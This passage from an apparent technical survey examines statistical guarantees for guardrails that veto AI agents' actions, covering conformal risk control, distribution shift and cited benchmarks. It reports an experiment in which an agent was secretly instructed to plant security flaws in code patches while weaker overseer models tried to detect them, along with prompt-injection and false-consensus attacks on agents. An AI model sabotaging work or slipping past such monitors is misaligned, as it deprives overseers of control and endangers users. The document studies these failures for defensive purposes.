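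In replays of recorded runs from six language models, attacks succeeded 39.7% of the time without a defence and never succeeded when the guardrail used a separate threshold for each role. But the guardrail also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, and task success fell from 35.1% to 25.2% even when the system could replace a suspicious value with a trusted one. Because the runs were replayed, these figures don't show how an agent would adapt after a veto.

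The experiments also show that a guardrail can meet its violation target without being useful. Rahman and colleagues compared two detectors. The better one ranked a violated field above a clean one 93% of the time, partly because it could see the attacker's text, and the weaker one did so 71% of the time. At a 2% target, the violation rate for destination fields stayed at or below 0.3% with either detector. When the attacks changed and a detector became nearly uninformative, recalibration still kept violations within the target, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

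### Why no method can cover every context

Barber and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doctor who gives patients 95% prediction intervals. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right 95% of the time overall, if they are right often enough for older patients. Each patient would prefer an interval that is 95% reliable for people exactly like them.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for each patient. If age, symptoms and test results can take any value on a continuous scale, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that something unusual happens at this combination of values. Earlier work, which Barber and colleagues restate, proves that a method with a valid guarantee for each patient must produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every such patient.

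A similar argument applies to a guardrail. Suppose contexts never repeat exactly, and the operator wants the chance that the guardrail admits an action that causes harm to be at most 1% in every context, whatever the true theory is. The calibration set can't distinguish a world where harm is certain in the new context from one where the action is safe. The guardrail can therefore admit the action with probability at most 1%, so it must veto at least 99% of proposals even in the safe world.

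Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement, so that the guarantee only has to hold within every group that makes up at least a share d of the population. A trivial way to achieve this is to tighten the overall target from b to b × d. They prove that no method can do essentially better if the groups can be any set of patients. To guarantee 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of actions, a guardrail would need an overall target of 0.01%.

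Useful guarantees are possible when the groups come from a limited list fixed in advance, as in multicalibration. For each new case, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious calibration among the listed groups that contain it. They show that this works well if the list is simple compared with the amount of data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several other relaxations of the strict requirement, some of which add assumptions about the distribution.

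### The price of a low target

The added 1 means that n labelled actions cannot support a target below 1/(n + 1), even if none of the admitted actions is harmful. A target of 1% needs at least 99 labels, and a target of one in a million needs at least 999,999. The high-probability version needs about three times as many labels at 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

These limits apply to each group separately. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 credential fields across all six models, which could support a target of about 3%, but a 1% guarantee at 95% confidence needed about 300. They therefore pooled credentials with destinations and commands. The resulting guarantee covers the pool as a whole, so the violation rate for credentials could still be high.

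An operator who calibrates each group separately can search for rare actions instead of waiting for them to turn up at random, because each group's calibration actions need to be exchangeable only with new actions from the same group.

The labels must also cover actions that the current guardrail would veto, because otherwise the operator can't tell whether a more permissive threshold is safe. A guarded agent's log doesn't contain the outcomes of those actions. Feng and colleagues label each proposed step from the user's goal, the screen and the action, without using what happened later. They can therefore label actions that were never carried out, but the guarantee then limits only what the labellers judged harmful.

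### From single actions to whole tasks

A limit on the average harm per action can still allow a high risk of harm over a long task, because small risks add up. At 1% per action, the chance of at least one admitted harm in 50 actions can be as high as 50%.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on complete runs of an agent. Each run includes the request, every tool call and its result, and the final answer. The method gives each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into

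run score = 1 − (1 − score of step 1) × (1 − score of step 2) × …

One very risky step or several moderately risky ones can make this score high. In the simplest case, each step either fails or succeeds, and a run's loss is 1 if the system accepts the run and at least one step fails. The proof of conformal risk control then applies with runs in place of actions. Steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

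Opoku and Banahene compared calibration on whole runs with calibration on the final answer alone, which can miss a bad source or a faulty tool result behind a plausible answer. In one test, they used questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset, and made the right passage harder to retrieve after calibration. With a target of 8%, calibration on final answers had a loss of 31.7%, while calibration on whole runs had a loss close to zero. Over the whole test, the whole-run method intervened in 68% of runs, compared with 45% for the final-answer method.

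A 1% target for whole tasks needs at least 99 labelled tasks, which can take much more work to collect than 99 labelled actions. A score completed only at the end of a run also comes too late to prevent a harmful deletion in the middle. Opoku and Banahene therefore add an alarm that works during the run and uses the same inequality as the betting test.

An operator could instead define the loss for each task as 1 if the guardrail admits any harmful action and 0 otherwise. On a recorded task, a stricter threshold can't increase this loss. But a live agent may respond to a veto by trying something worse, so a stricter threshold could cause more harm. The operator would then need to run separate tasks at each threshold and use a method such as *Learn then Test*, which doesn't assume that the loss falls as the threshold gets stricter.

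### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies these ideas to text as a language model writes it. A second model, the guardrail, checks each claim when the language model finishes it. If the claim looks too risky, the system deletes it and generates another from the same point. If the language model gets stuck, the system disturbs the model's stored internal state to encourage different continuations.

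The paper calculates an upper limit on the average risk at a given setting, using the same probability inequalities as *Learn then Test*. For example, if 1,000 calibration outputs have an average risk score of 5%, the limit at 95% confidence is just under 7%. The method can also test many settings and return those that meet a chosen target. The paper states the first guarantee as a limit on the risk of an individual output, but the inequalities in its proof limit only the average.

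Another theorem in the paper is not true in general. It states that, without the disturbances, the system produces the language model's original distribution restricted to acceptable outputs. Suppose the model begins with claim X half the time and claim Y the other half, and both are acceptable. Every continuation of X is acceptable, but only 10% of the continuations of Y are. Among acceptable complete outputs, 91% begin with X. But the system regenerates only the latest claim, so only half of its outputs begin with X. This error does not affect the limit on average risk.

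Kang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of harmful requests, to which they added text designed to defeat the language models' safety training. The average risk stayed below the target of 0.10 in every setting they tested. The system took about 7 seconds per request, or less than 5 when it stored intermediate results. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and gave a higher average risk.

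In all these figures, "risk" means one minus the guardrail model's probability that the text is safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on this model's quality. If the model gives a dangerous answer a 98% chance of being safe, the answer adds only 0.02 to the total risk, and adding more calibration outputs scored the same way would not correct that.

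## Conformal guarantees after the distribution shifts

Conformal calibration sets a sound threshold only if new actions resemble the labelled ones. In the running example, the guardrail with a single estimate met its 1% target by admitting everything. When rare actions make up half of the proposals, the harm rate under the same threshold rises to 15%. The theorem no longer applies because it requires the labelled actions and the next one to be exchangeable.

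Several extensions of the method keep some guarantee after a shift. In general, the less the operator has to know about the shift, the weaker the guarantee.

### A known change in the mix

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use the covariate-shift weights described earlier to correct the conformal threshold instead of the model's estimates. The weight w(x) is again a likelihood ratio, the probability of input x in the new mix divided by its probability in the old one.

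Angelopoulos and colleagues give the version that a guardrail needs. For a proposed action x, the guardrail uses the highest threshold C for which

(total weight of harmful labelled actions with an estimate of at most C, plus w(x)) / (total weight of all labelled actions, plus w(x)) ≤ b.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. With the right weights, the average loss on the new mix is at most the target b.

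To see why, suppose we pool the labelled actions with the new one and forget which is which. If the actions were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, each action's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so the weighted average loss over the pool is the new action's expected loss.

In the running example, the weights are again 50 for rare actions and about 0.505 for common ones, which gives the correct harm rate of 15%. At a 1% target, the guardrail with a single estimate now vetoes everything. The guardrail that estimates harm at 0.5% for rare actions and 0.1% for common ones admitted both kinds at this target without weights. With weights, the 0.5% threshold fails and the 0.3% threshold passes, so it vetoes the rare actions and still admits the common ones.

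The cost is a less precise threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues measure it with a rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 10,000 labelled actions this comes to about 396, because nearly all the information about harm now comes from 100 heavily weighted cases.

The formula makes the guardrail veto sufficiently unfamiliar actions. With a total weight of 10,000 and a 1% target, no threshold passes for an action whose weight exceeds about 101, so the guardrail vetoes it whatever its harm estimate. A kind of action that never occurred in the old mix has infinite weight. But the operator has to recognise that the action is new to give it that weight, and an estimated weight can be far too low.

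Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They made some inputs more common in the test data and aimed for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals contained it only 82% of the time, and weighted intervals 91%. Weighted intervals did about as well when the weights were estimated from unlabelled data. For these estimates, they trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and used its odds that an input was new as the weight. One classifier they tried sometimes gave a probability of 100%, which would have produced an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 99%.

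Capping the weights makes them less variable but generally biases the estimated risk, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes. A full guarantee for estimated weights would also have to account for the errors in estimating them. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds at every size of the calibration set, so an operator can keep adding labels, but it takes the weights as given.

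### A change of limited size

An operator who doesn't know the new mix might still know that it can't differ much from the old one. The usual measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the running example it is 49%, because the probability of a rare action rises from 1% to 50%.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a shift changes the coverage of a conformal prediction set by at most this distance. The same argument applies to a guardrail. Under the old mix, the probability that an action is harmful and the guardrail admits it is 0.3%, so under the new mix it is at most 0.3% + 49% = 49.3%. The true probability is 15%. The bound is correct but useless to an operator with a 1% target. It would stay within that target only if the share of rare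 actions rose from 1% to no more than 1.7%. The paper also notes that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions' densities.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more flexible bound. The operator gives each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The miss rate is then at most

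target + the sum over calibration cases of (the case's share of the total weight) × dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. This holds for any data at all. If the cases are independent and each is at a distance d from the new one, dᵢ is at most 2d − d². In the running example that is 74%, so the simpler bound is better there. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the result from miss rates to other losses.

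The weights help most when the distribution drifts slowly. If each case weighs 1% less than the one after it, and the distribution moves by at most 0.01 percentage points per step, the shift adds at most 2 percentage points to the miss rate, however long the log is. After a sudden change, the shift adds at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of labelled cases since the change. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 0.7 percentage points after 500.

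However, these weights never add up to more than 99, so the new case makes up at least 1% of the total, which is enough to use up a guardrail's entire 1% target. If the weights fell by 0.1% per step instead, the new case's share could be as low as 0.1%, but the operator would need about 4,600 labelled actions after a sudden change to bring the added term down to 1%.

Barber and colleagues tested the 1% weights on 3,444 records from the Australian electricity market. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time, and weighted intervals 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary intervals reached 89.9%, so the drift had caused the shortfall. Unlike the likelihood-ratio weights, these fixed weights keep the full guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

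Barber and colleagues warn that the bound is meaningless when it is very large, and that without further assumptions no method can guarantee coverage for data unlike anything seen before. *CRC-Screen* (2026) reports this problem in a system that screens synthetic DNA orders for hazardous sequences. When the test sequences came from a biological family missing from the calibration data, the measured distances were between 0.19 and 0.44. At the targets the paper tests, the distance term matters far more than the size of the calibration set.

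### A change that depends on the guardrail

Likelihood-ratio weights assume that the new mix of actions doesn't depend on the calibration data. An agent that learns from vetoes breaks this assumption, because the vetoes depend on the threshold and the threshold depends on the calibration data. Suppose the agent turns to rare actions only once it finds that the guardrail admits them. If the calibration set happens to contain few harms, the threshold will be too lenient, and the agent will respond by proposing more dangerous actions.

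*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this feedback covariate shift and credits Fannjiang and colleagues with solving it for a single step. They weight each labelled action by a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the agent would propose the action if the guardrail had been calibrated on all the *other* cases, including the new one. The denominator is the action's probability in the old mix.

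The argument about the unordered pile explains why this works and how to extend it to many steps. Whatever process generated the data, the chance that a given case came last is

(total probability of the orderings in which it comes last) / (total probability of all orderings).

When data are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally probable. Without exchangeability, the operator has to calculate how probable each ordering is. If each action's risk of harm stays the same, the harm rates contribute the same factor to every ordering's probability, so they cancel when the orderings are compared. The operator therefore doesn't need the true theory of harm, but does need to know how the agent would have chosen its actions if the same events had happened in a different order.

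That is realistic when the person who analyses the data also controls the algorithm that chooses the next experiment, as in the setting Fannjiang and colleagues studied. An operator of a language-model agent would have to work out what the agent would have proposed after histories that never happened. The calculation also grows very fast, since eleven cases already have about 40 million orderings. Tibshirani and colleagues call the general problem "combinatorially hard".

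### Any change at all

Another approach makes no assumption about the shift and corrects the threshold as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets. Their method keeps a setting, a, which is the miss rate that the conformal procedure aims for at the moment. After each outcome it changes the setting:

new a = a + γ × (b − miss)

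Here b is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the true answer fell outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the setting, which widens the next prediction set, while a success raises the setting slightly.

If a falls below 0, the procedure returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and a must rise. If a exceeds 1, the procedure returns an empty set, so it must miss and a must fall. No single step is larger than γ, so a always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the changes over T steps gives

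final a − starting a = γ × (T × b − number of misses).

The left side can't be larger in size than max(starting a, 1 − starting a) + γ. Dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − b| ≤ (max(starting a, 1 − starting a) + γ) / (γT).

If the target and starting setting are both 1% and the step size is 0.01, the numerator is exactly 1 and the bound is 100/T, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 10,000 steps. The derivation uses no probabilities, so the result holds even if an opponent chooses the data.

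A step size of 0.1 would shorten the wait to about 1,100 steps, but the setting would then swing between very cautious and very lenient values. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. They predicted the volatility of share prices and measured coverage for each day over the surrounding 500 trading days. The adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as chance variation allows. With a fixed setting, coverage for Fannie Mae's shares failed during the 2008 financial crisis.

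A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds the error over shorter stretches and doesn't require knowing how large the shift is. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), steps that shrink at a suitable rate preserve the long-run guarantee and let the threshold settle when the data are independent and identically distributed.

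### The same rule for a guardrail

Conformal decision theory (Lekeufack et al., 2024) applies this rule to decisions. Its main condition, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) explains, is that the decisions be "eventually safe", meaning that enough caution must bring losses down to an acceptable level. A guardrail meets this condition if vetoing everything is safe.

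The operator can adjust the veto threshold directly:

new C = C + γ × (b − loss)

The loss is 1 if the guardrail admitted an action that caused harm, and 0 otherwise. Once C is below 0 the guardrail vetoes everything, so C never falls below −γ. The same addition as before then gives

number of harms in T proposals ≤ bT + (starting C)/γ + 1.

With a starting threshold of 1% and a step size of 0.01, the guardrail never allows more than two harms above its target. This is a much stronger guarantee than the two-sided bound above, but it covers total harms since the start of the log, so a long safe period leaves room for many harms later. In the running example, a 1% target allows 100 harms over the first 10,000 actions but only 30 occur, so the threshold climbs from 1% to 71%. After the shift, about 500 more actions and 75 more harms occur before the threshold is low enough for the guardrail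 to veto anything. The posterior average needed about the same number.

The operator can prevent this by capping the threshold at 1%. The bound still holds because the cap only makes the guardrail stricter. With the cap, a single harm lowers the threshold to 0.01%, and the guardrail vetoes the next 29 actions whatever they are. On the new mix, it admits about one proposal in 15, and 15% of the admitted actions cause harm. In the long run, exactly 1% of all proposals cause harm, as the operator asked. But the guardrail achieves this by switching between admitting everything and vetoing everything, so it blocks harmless common actions as often as dangerous rare ones.

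The method avoids one difficulty of learning from a guarded agent's log, because it doesn't need to know what a vetoed action would have done. It only needs to know that the veto itself did no harm.

The rule does need to know the outcomes of the actions it admits. Overman and Bayati show that learning those outcomes late adds at most one harm for each action taken during the delay. If the company takes 500 more actions before it notices a missing backup, the guarantee allows up to 500 extra harms. Random recording errors that average out have little effect in the long run, but systematic errors are worse. If the company notices only a third of all harms, the rule keeps *recorded* harms at 1% while the true rate can be 3%.

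Like the betting test, the rule reacts only after a harm. Even if the threshold starts at zero, the bound is bT + 1, so it always allows at least one harm. Suppose the target is one irreversible disaster per million actions. A disaster among the first thousand would not violate the guarantee. The guardrail could then veto everything for about the next million actions to restore the average, but that would not undo the damage. This kind of guarantee therefore doesn't protect against irreversible harm. Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

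### Starting from refusal

Khosravi and Huo also adjust the threshold during use, but their system begins by refusing everything. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, it runs a separate bet that the threshold is safe, whereas the betting test described earlier looked for evidence that the guardrail underestimates harm. The stake grows when answers that the threshold would admit turn out to be right, and shrinks when they turn out to be wrong. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe threshold is unlikely ever to build up a large stake. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose stake is large enough, and releases nothing if no threshold qualifies.

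In the experiments, language models answered exam questions and an automatic checker marked the answers. The share of released answers that were wrong had to stay below a limit at every moment. Khosravi and Huo sorted the questions by the model's confidence and rearranged them to imitate adverse shifts. They ran ten streams in each of 16 settings, 12 with medical questions and four with school mathematics.

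| Method | Streams that broke the limit (of 160) | Settings with nothing released (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 40 | 10 |
| Weights for drift (Barber and colleagues) | 99 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 136 | 0 |

The table shows that the new method released no answers in nine of the 16 settings, although the abstract describes it as the only method that both stayed within the limit and released answers in every setting. A system that always refused would also have stayed within the limit. The comparison also puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage, because that method guarantees only a long-run average over all questions and nothing about the released answers at each moment.

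The theoretical guarantee also depends on assumptions about the shift. It requires that the set of safe thresholds change little between scheduled resets, and it allows an excess over the limit that shrinks as the system releases more answers. In the running example, a gambler who had bet at the best odds on the old mix would have built up a very large stake after 10,000 actions. So without a reset, the guardrail would keep admitting everything for about 160 actions after the shift, and about 24 of those would cause harm, fewer than the 75 above.

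The method also depends on a checker that grades every answer, including the ones the system withholds. Otherwise a system that starts by refusing everything would never gather evidence. Grading is easy for exam questions, but for an agent's action, such as a deletion, the checker would have to judge what the action would have done without carrying it out.

### Adjusting an overseer's caution

Overman and Bayati use conformal decision theory to choose among an agent's proposals instead of simply vetoing them. The agent scores how useful each candidate action is. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score each candidate, and the system adds up how far their scores differ from their scores for a safe default action. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

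usefulness − λ × total difference.

The number λ sets the level of caution. It rises after each loss and falls otherwise, by the same rule as before. When λ is high enough, the system always picks the default.

In the main test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, each with a different amount of effort. The experimenters secretly told it to put a security flaw in the highest-effort patch about half the time. The lowest-effort patch was the safe default. Ten overseers, each a call to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the patch and four random files from the project.

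The share of sabotaged patches stayed close to the target. Always choosing the default solved 12% of the issues with no sabotage, while always choosing the highest-effort patch solved 29% with 55% sabotage. These two results allow a useful comparison. A biased coin that picked the highest-effort patch just often enough to match the method's sabotage rate would have solved almost as many issues on average:

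| Target | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues a coin would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The largest gap in the table is 1.2 percentage points, or fewer than four issues out of 300. So the close match to the target is evidence that the update rule works, but only weak evidence that the overseers can recognise sabotage. A better panel would lead to more solved issues at the same target.

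When the experimenters suddenly raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the rule kept the realised rate within about two percentage points of the target. Under a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable acceptance threshold, the rate went well above the target.

A second test used a text adventure game with labels for unethical actions. Over 100 steps, the violation rate was 6.2% with a 5% target and 10.9% with a 10% target, compared with 21.5% for an unconstrained agent. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the strictest target. In the software test, the experimenters had planted the flaws and could tell the system right away whether it had chosen one, whereas a real operator might learn of such a flaw only after an attacker had used it.

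### When other agents change the scores

All the weighting methods above need some account of how the new cases differ from the old ones. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) study a shift in which the questions stay the same. They calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, aiming for answer sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. They then gave the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

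Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When each model had its own threshold, Gemma-9B stayed at 90% while Qwen-7B fell to 61%. Coverage fell most on questions where the models were unsure but their answer sets had still usually contained the right answer. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%.

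Likelihood-ratio weights can't correct this because the questions have the same distribution as before, so every weight is 1. An operator could treat the conversation as part of the input, but would then need to know how often each conversation will occur, and the attacker can change that after seeing the operator's estimate.

The failure also affects decisions. Hu and Su tested a published safety rule under which the system acts alone if only one answer remains in the set and asks a person otherwise. On questions where the false consensus had changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the attacker's answer without asking anyone 12% of the time. For the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%. A guardrail that reads an agent's messages could be influenced in the same way if the agent insists in them that an action is safe.

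Recalibrating on questions that included the false consensus restored coverage to 90%, but only because the answer sets grew. The system then acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. To recalibrate this way, the operator would also need labelled examples of the attack in advance.

Monitoring average coverage is unreliable because it can hide a large drop on a small group of questions. An attacker who targeted the 10% of questions on which the combined predictor was least confident cut coverage on those questions from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. A method such as adaptive conformal inference, which responds to the overall miss rate, would correct for the four-point overall drop but could still leave most of the coverage loss on the targeted questions.

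## How predictive guardrails for language-model agents perform

Several guardrails for language-model agents now predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. Few output a probability of harm, and their developers have mostly measured how agents behave with the guardrail in place, not how accurate its estimates are.

### Forecasts in words and in hidden states

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for an agent that operates a computer. The model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts how the screen will change and how the action could affect the rest of the task, and lists the policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must propose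 another action. The score represents the severity of the predicted violations, so 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of harm.

On 100 tasks from the benchmark OS-Harm, the agent complied with the policies in 99 tasks with SafePred and in 87 without it, and it completed 35 tasks rather than 22. The value of predicting far ahead is less clear. Of the 44 tasks with long-term risks, the agent complied in 41 without any guardrail, so SafePred could improve compliance in only three. Chen and colleagues' other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, one more than without a guardrail. The 35% they report for these tasks is the figure for all 100.

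In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a guard that first summarises how a run is likely to continue and then labels it safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Across four benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes fell from 39.7% without a guard to 7.1% with it. The forecasts contributed to this drop. On three of the benchmarks, the rate was 7.2% with the full guard, 12.3% when it skipped the summary, and 5.2% when it was given a summary of what actually happened next. Early forecasts were much less useful, with a rate of 28% when the guard was given only the first quarter of a run, compared with 43% without a guard.

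*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts with a small recurrent network rather than in words. The network keeps a compact numerical summary of the run, predicts how the proposed action will change it, and derives one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up, all in about 25 milliseconds. The second score is not a probability. Its training target is 1 at one step before a hazardous action, 0.51 at two steps and 0.26 at three, so it partly measures how close the hazard is.

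Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs from *SafetyDrift* (2026), a benchmark of gradually escalating risks. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed harms. They then kept the same thresholds on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safe runs with a false alarm | Unsafe runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for calibration | 3.7% | 96.3% |
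| AgentDojo | 29.4% | 76.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 9.8% | 77.2% |

The 3.7% false-alarm rate appears to be one alarm in 27 safe runs, so the true rate on the calibration benchmark could be as high as 16%, but the rise on AgentDojo is still clear. In the same tests, SafePred caught only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs. That is far from the near-perfect compliance in its developers' own experiments, though the two measures differ.

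### A probability from a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, first released as Pro2Guard, that estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe for the rest of its run.

An expert first chooses some yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a state. The monitor then counts the moves between states in recorded runs. If the runs left state i a total of nᵢ times, and nᵢⱼ of those moves led to state j, the estimated probability of that move is

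(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of states that can follow state i. The added 1 gives every possible move some probability, even if no recorded run contains it.

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, so the transition probabilities determine the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen. At each step it has a 60% chance of returning to safety, a 30% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of exceeding the time limit. Its chance of returning in time is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If the threshold θ is 90%, the monitor intervenes by stopping the robot or adding a warning to its prompt.

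Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the estimate is within ε of the true chain's value with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses a number B that measures how strongly errors in single moves can affect the long-run result. With enough visits to each state, the estimated probability of every move is accurate to within ε/B, so the error in the long-run result is at most B × ε/B = ε.

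For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For self-driving cars, B is at least 10 million, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and tiny errors in the rare moves add up. Wang and colleagues therefore leave out the added 1 for cars. This reduces the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs but treats any move missing from the records as impossible. All their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee did not cover any monitor they tested. The guarantee would also be too loose for a 1% veto threshold, since it allows an error of ten percentage points.

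More fundamentally, the guarantee assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. Wang and colleagues say the guarantee does not cover "misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction". In the running example, if the chosen facts don't separate rare actions from common ones, the chain will learn the same 0.3% harm rate for both. The monitor's warnings can also invalidate the chain, because a robot that responds to them behaves differently from the one in the recorded runs.

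In the household tests, stopping the robot at θ = 90% cut unsafe outcomes from 41% to 2.6%, but task completion fell from 59% to 10%. With warnings at the same threshold, unsafe outcomes were 14% and task completion was 48%. In the driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms at θ = 30%, where it intervenes only if it estimates the chance of a violation at above 70%. It raised false alarms in 75% of safe scenarios at θ = 50%, and in all of them at θ = 70%. Wang and colleagues call the risk estimates "well-calibrated", but don't compare them with how often violations occurred.

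### From forecast to safer action

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, study the steps between the forecast and the agent's behaviour. They used the environments HarnessAudit, which has digital workflows with limits on the tools, records and information flows an agent may use, and IS-Bench, which has simulated household tasks. A language model predicted the consequences of actions the same way as in SafePred.

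The study compares three settings: the agent had no forecasts, could ask for a forecast but ignore it (advisory), or had to revise any action the guardrail blocked (veto). In the table, the digital scores run from 0 to 100. "Safe success" is the percentage of household runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Model | Setting | Digital safety | Digital completion | Household success | Household safe success |
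|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| | advisory | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 24.2 |
| | veto | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | none | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 20.4 |
| | advisory | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 20.0 |
| | veto | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | none | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 28.3 |
| | advisory | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 28.9 |
| | veto | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2 | 21.2 |
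| GPT-5.6-Terra | none | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| | advisory | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 22.0 |
| | veto | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 26.0 |

The veto raised digital safety for all four models, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, and reduced completion for three of them. On the household tasks, only Gemini had more safe successes with the veto than without forecasts. Small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success rate was 5.5 points lower in the household advisory setting than in the setting without forecasts, even though it never requested a forecast.

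The veto also used more tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. It used about 850,000 per digital task, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without forecasts. On household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many.

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts on their own by giving seven models the start of a recorded run and asking whether a particular upcoming action would be risky. The action ranged from the next one to the sixth in digital tasks, and from the next one to the third in household tasks. For several models, risk recall, the share of risky actions that the model flagged, fell sharply after the first action, even when accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay stable while recall falls because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never flags any is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

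Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts in the veto setting to see whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, they found:

| What the guardrail used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Forecast with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox test | 84.7 | 78.3 |

They conclude that safety gains need not come from faithful use of the forecasts, which goes a little further than the experiment shows. When the explanation was irrelevant, the guardrail still had the original yes-or-no risk judgement, so it could block the right actions. When the forecast was inverted, the guardrail blocked actions that the model considered safe, which were presumably most of them. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so inverted forecasts gave Gemini a perfect safety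 score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7.

In the sandbox test, the system ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and checked what happened. This was no safer than ordinary forecasts for Qwen and GLM, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Violations remained with all three models. The sandbox tests one action at a time, so it can miss harm that depends on what the agent does later.

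### Why yes-or-no labels do not measure calibration

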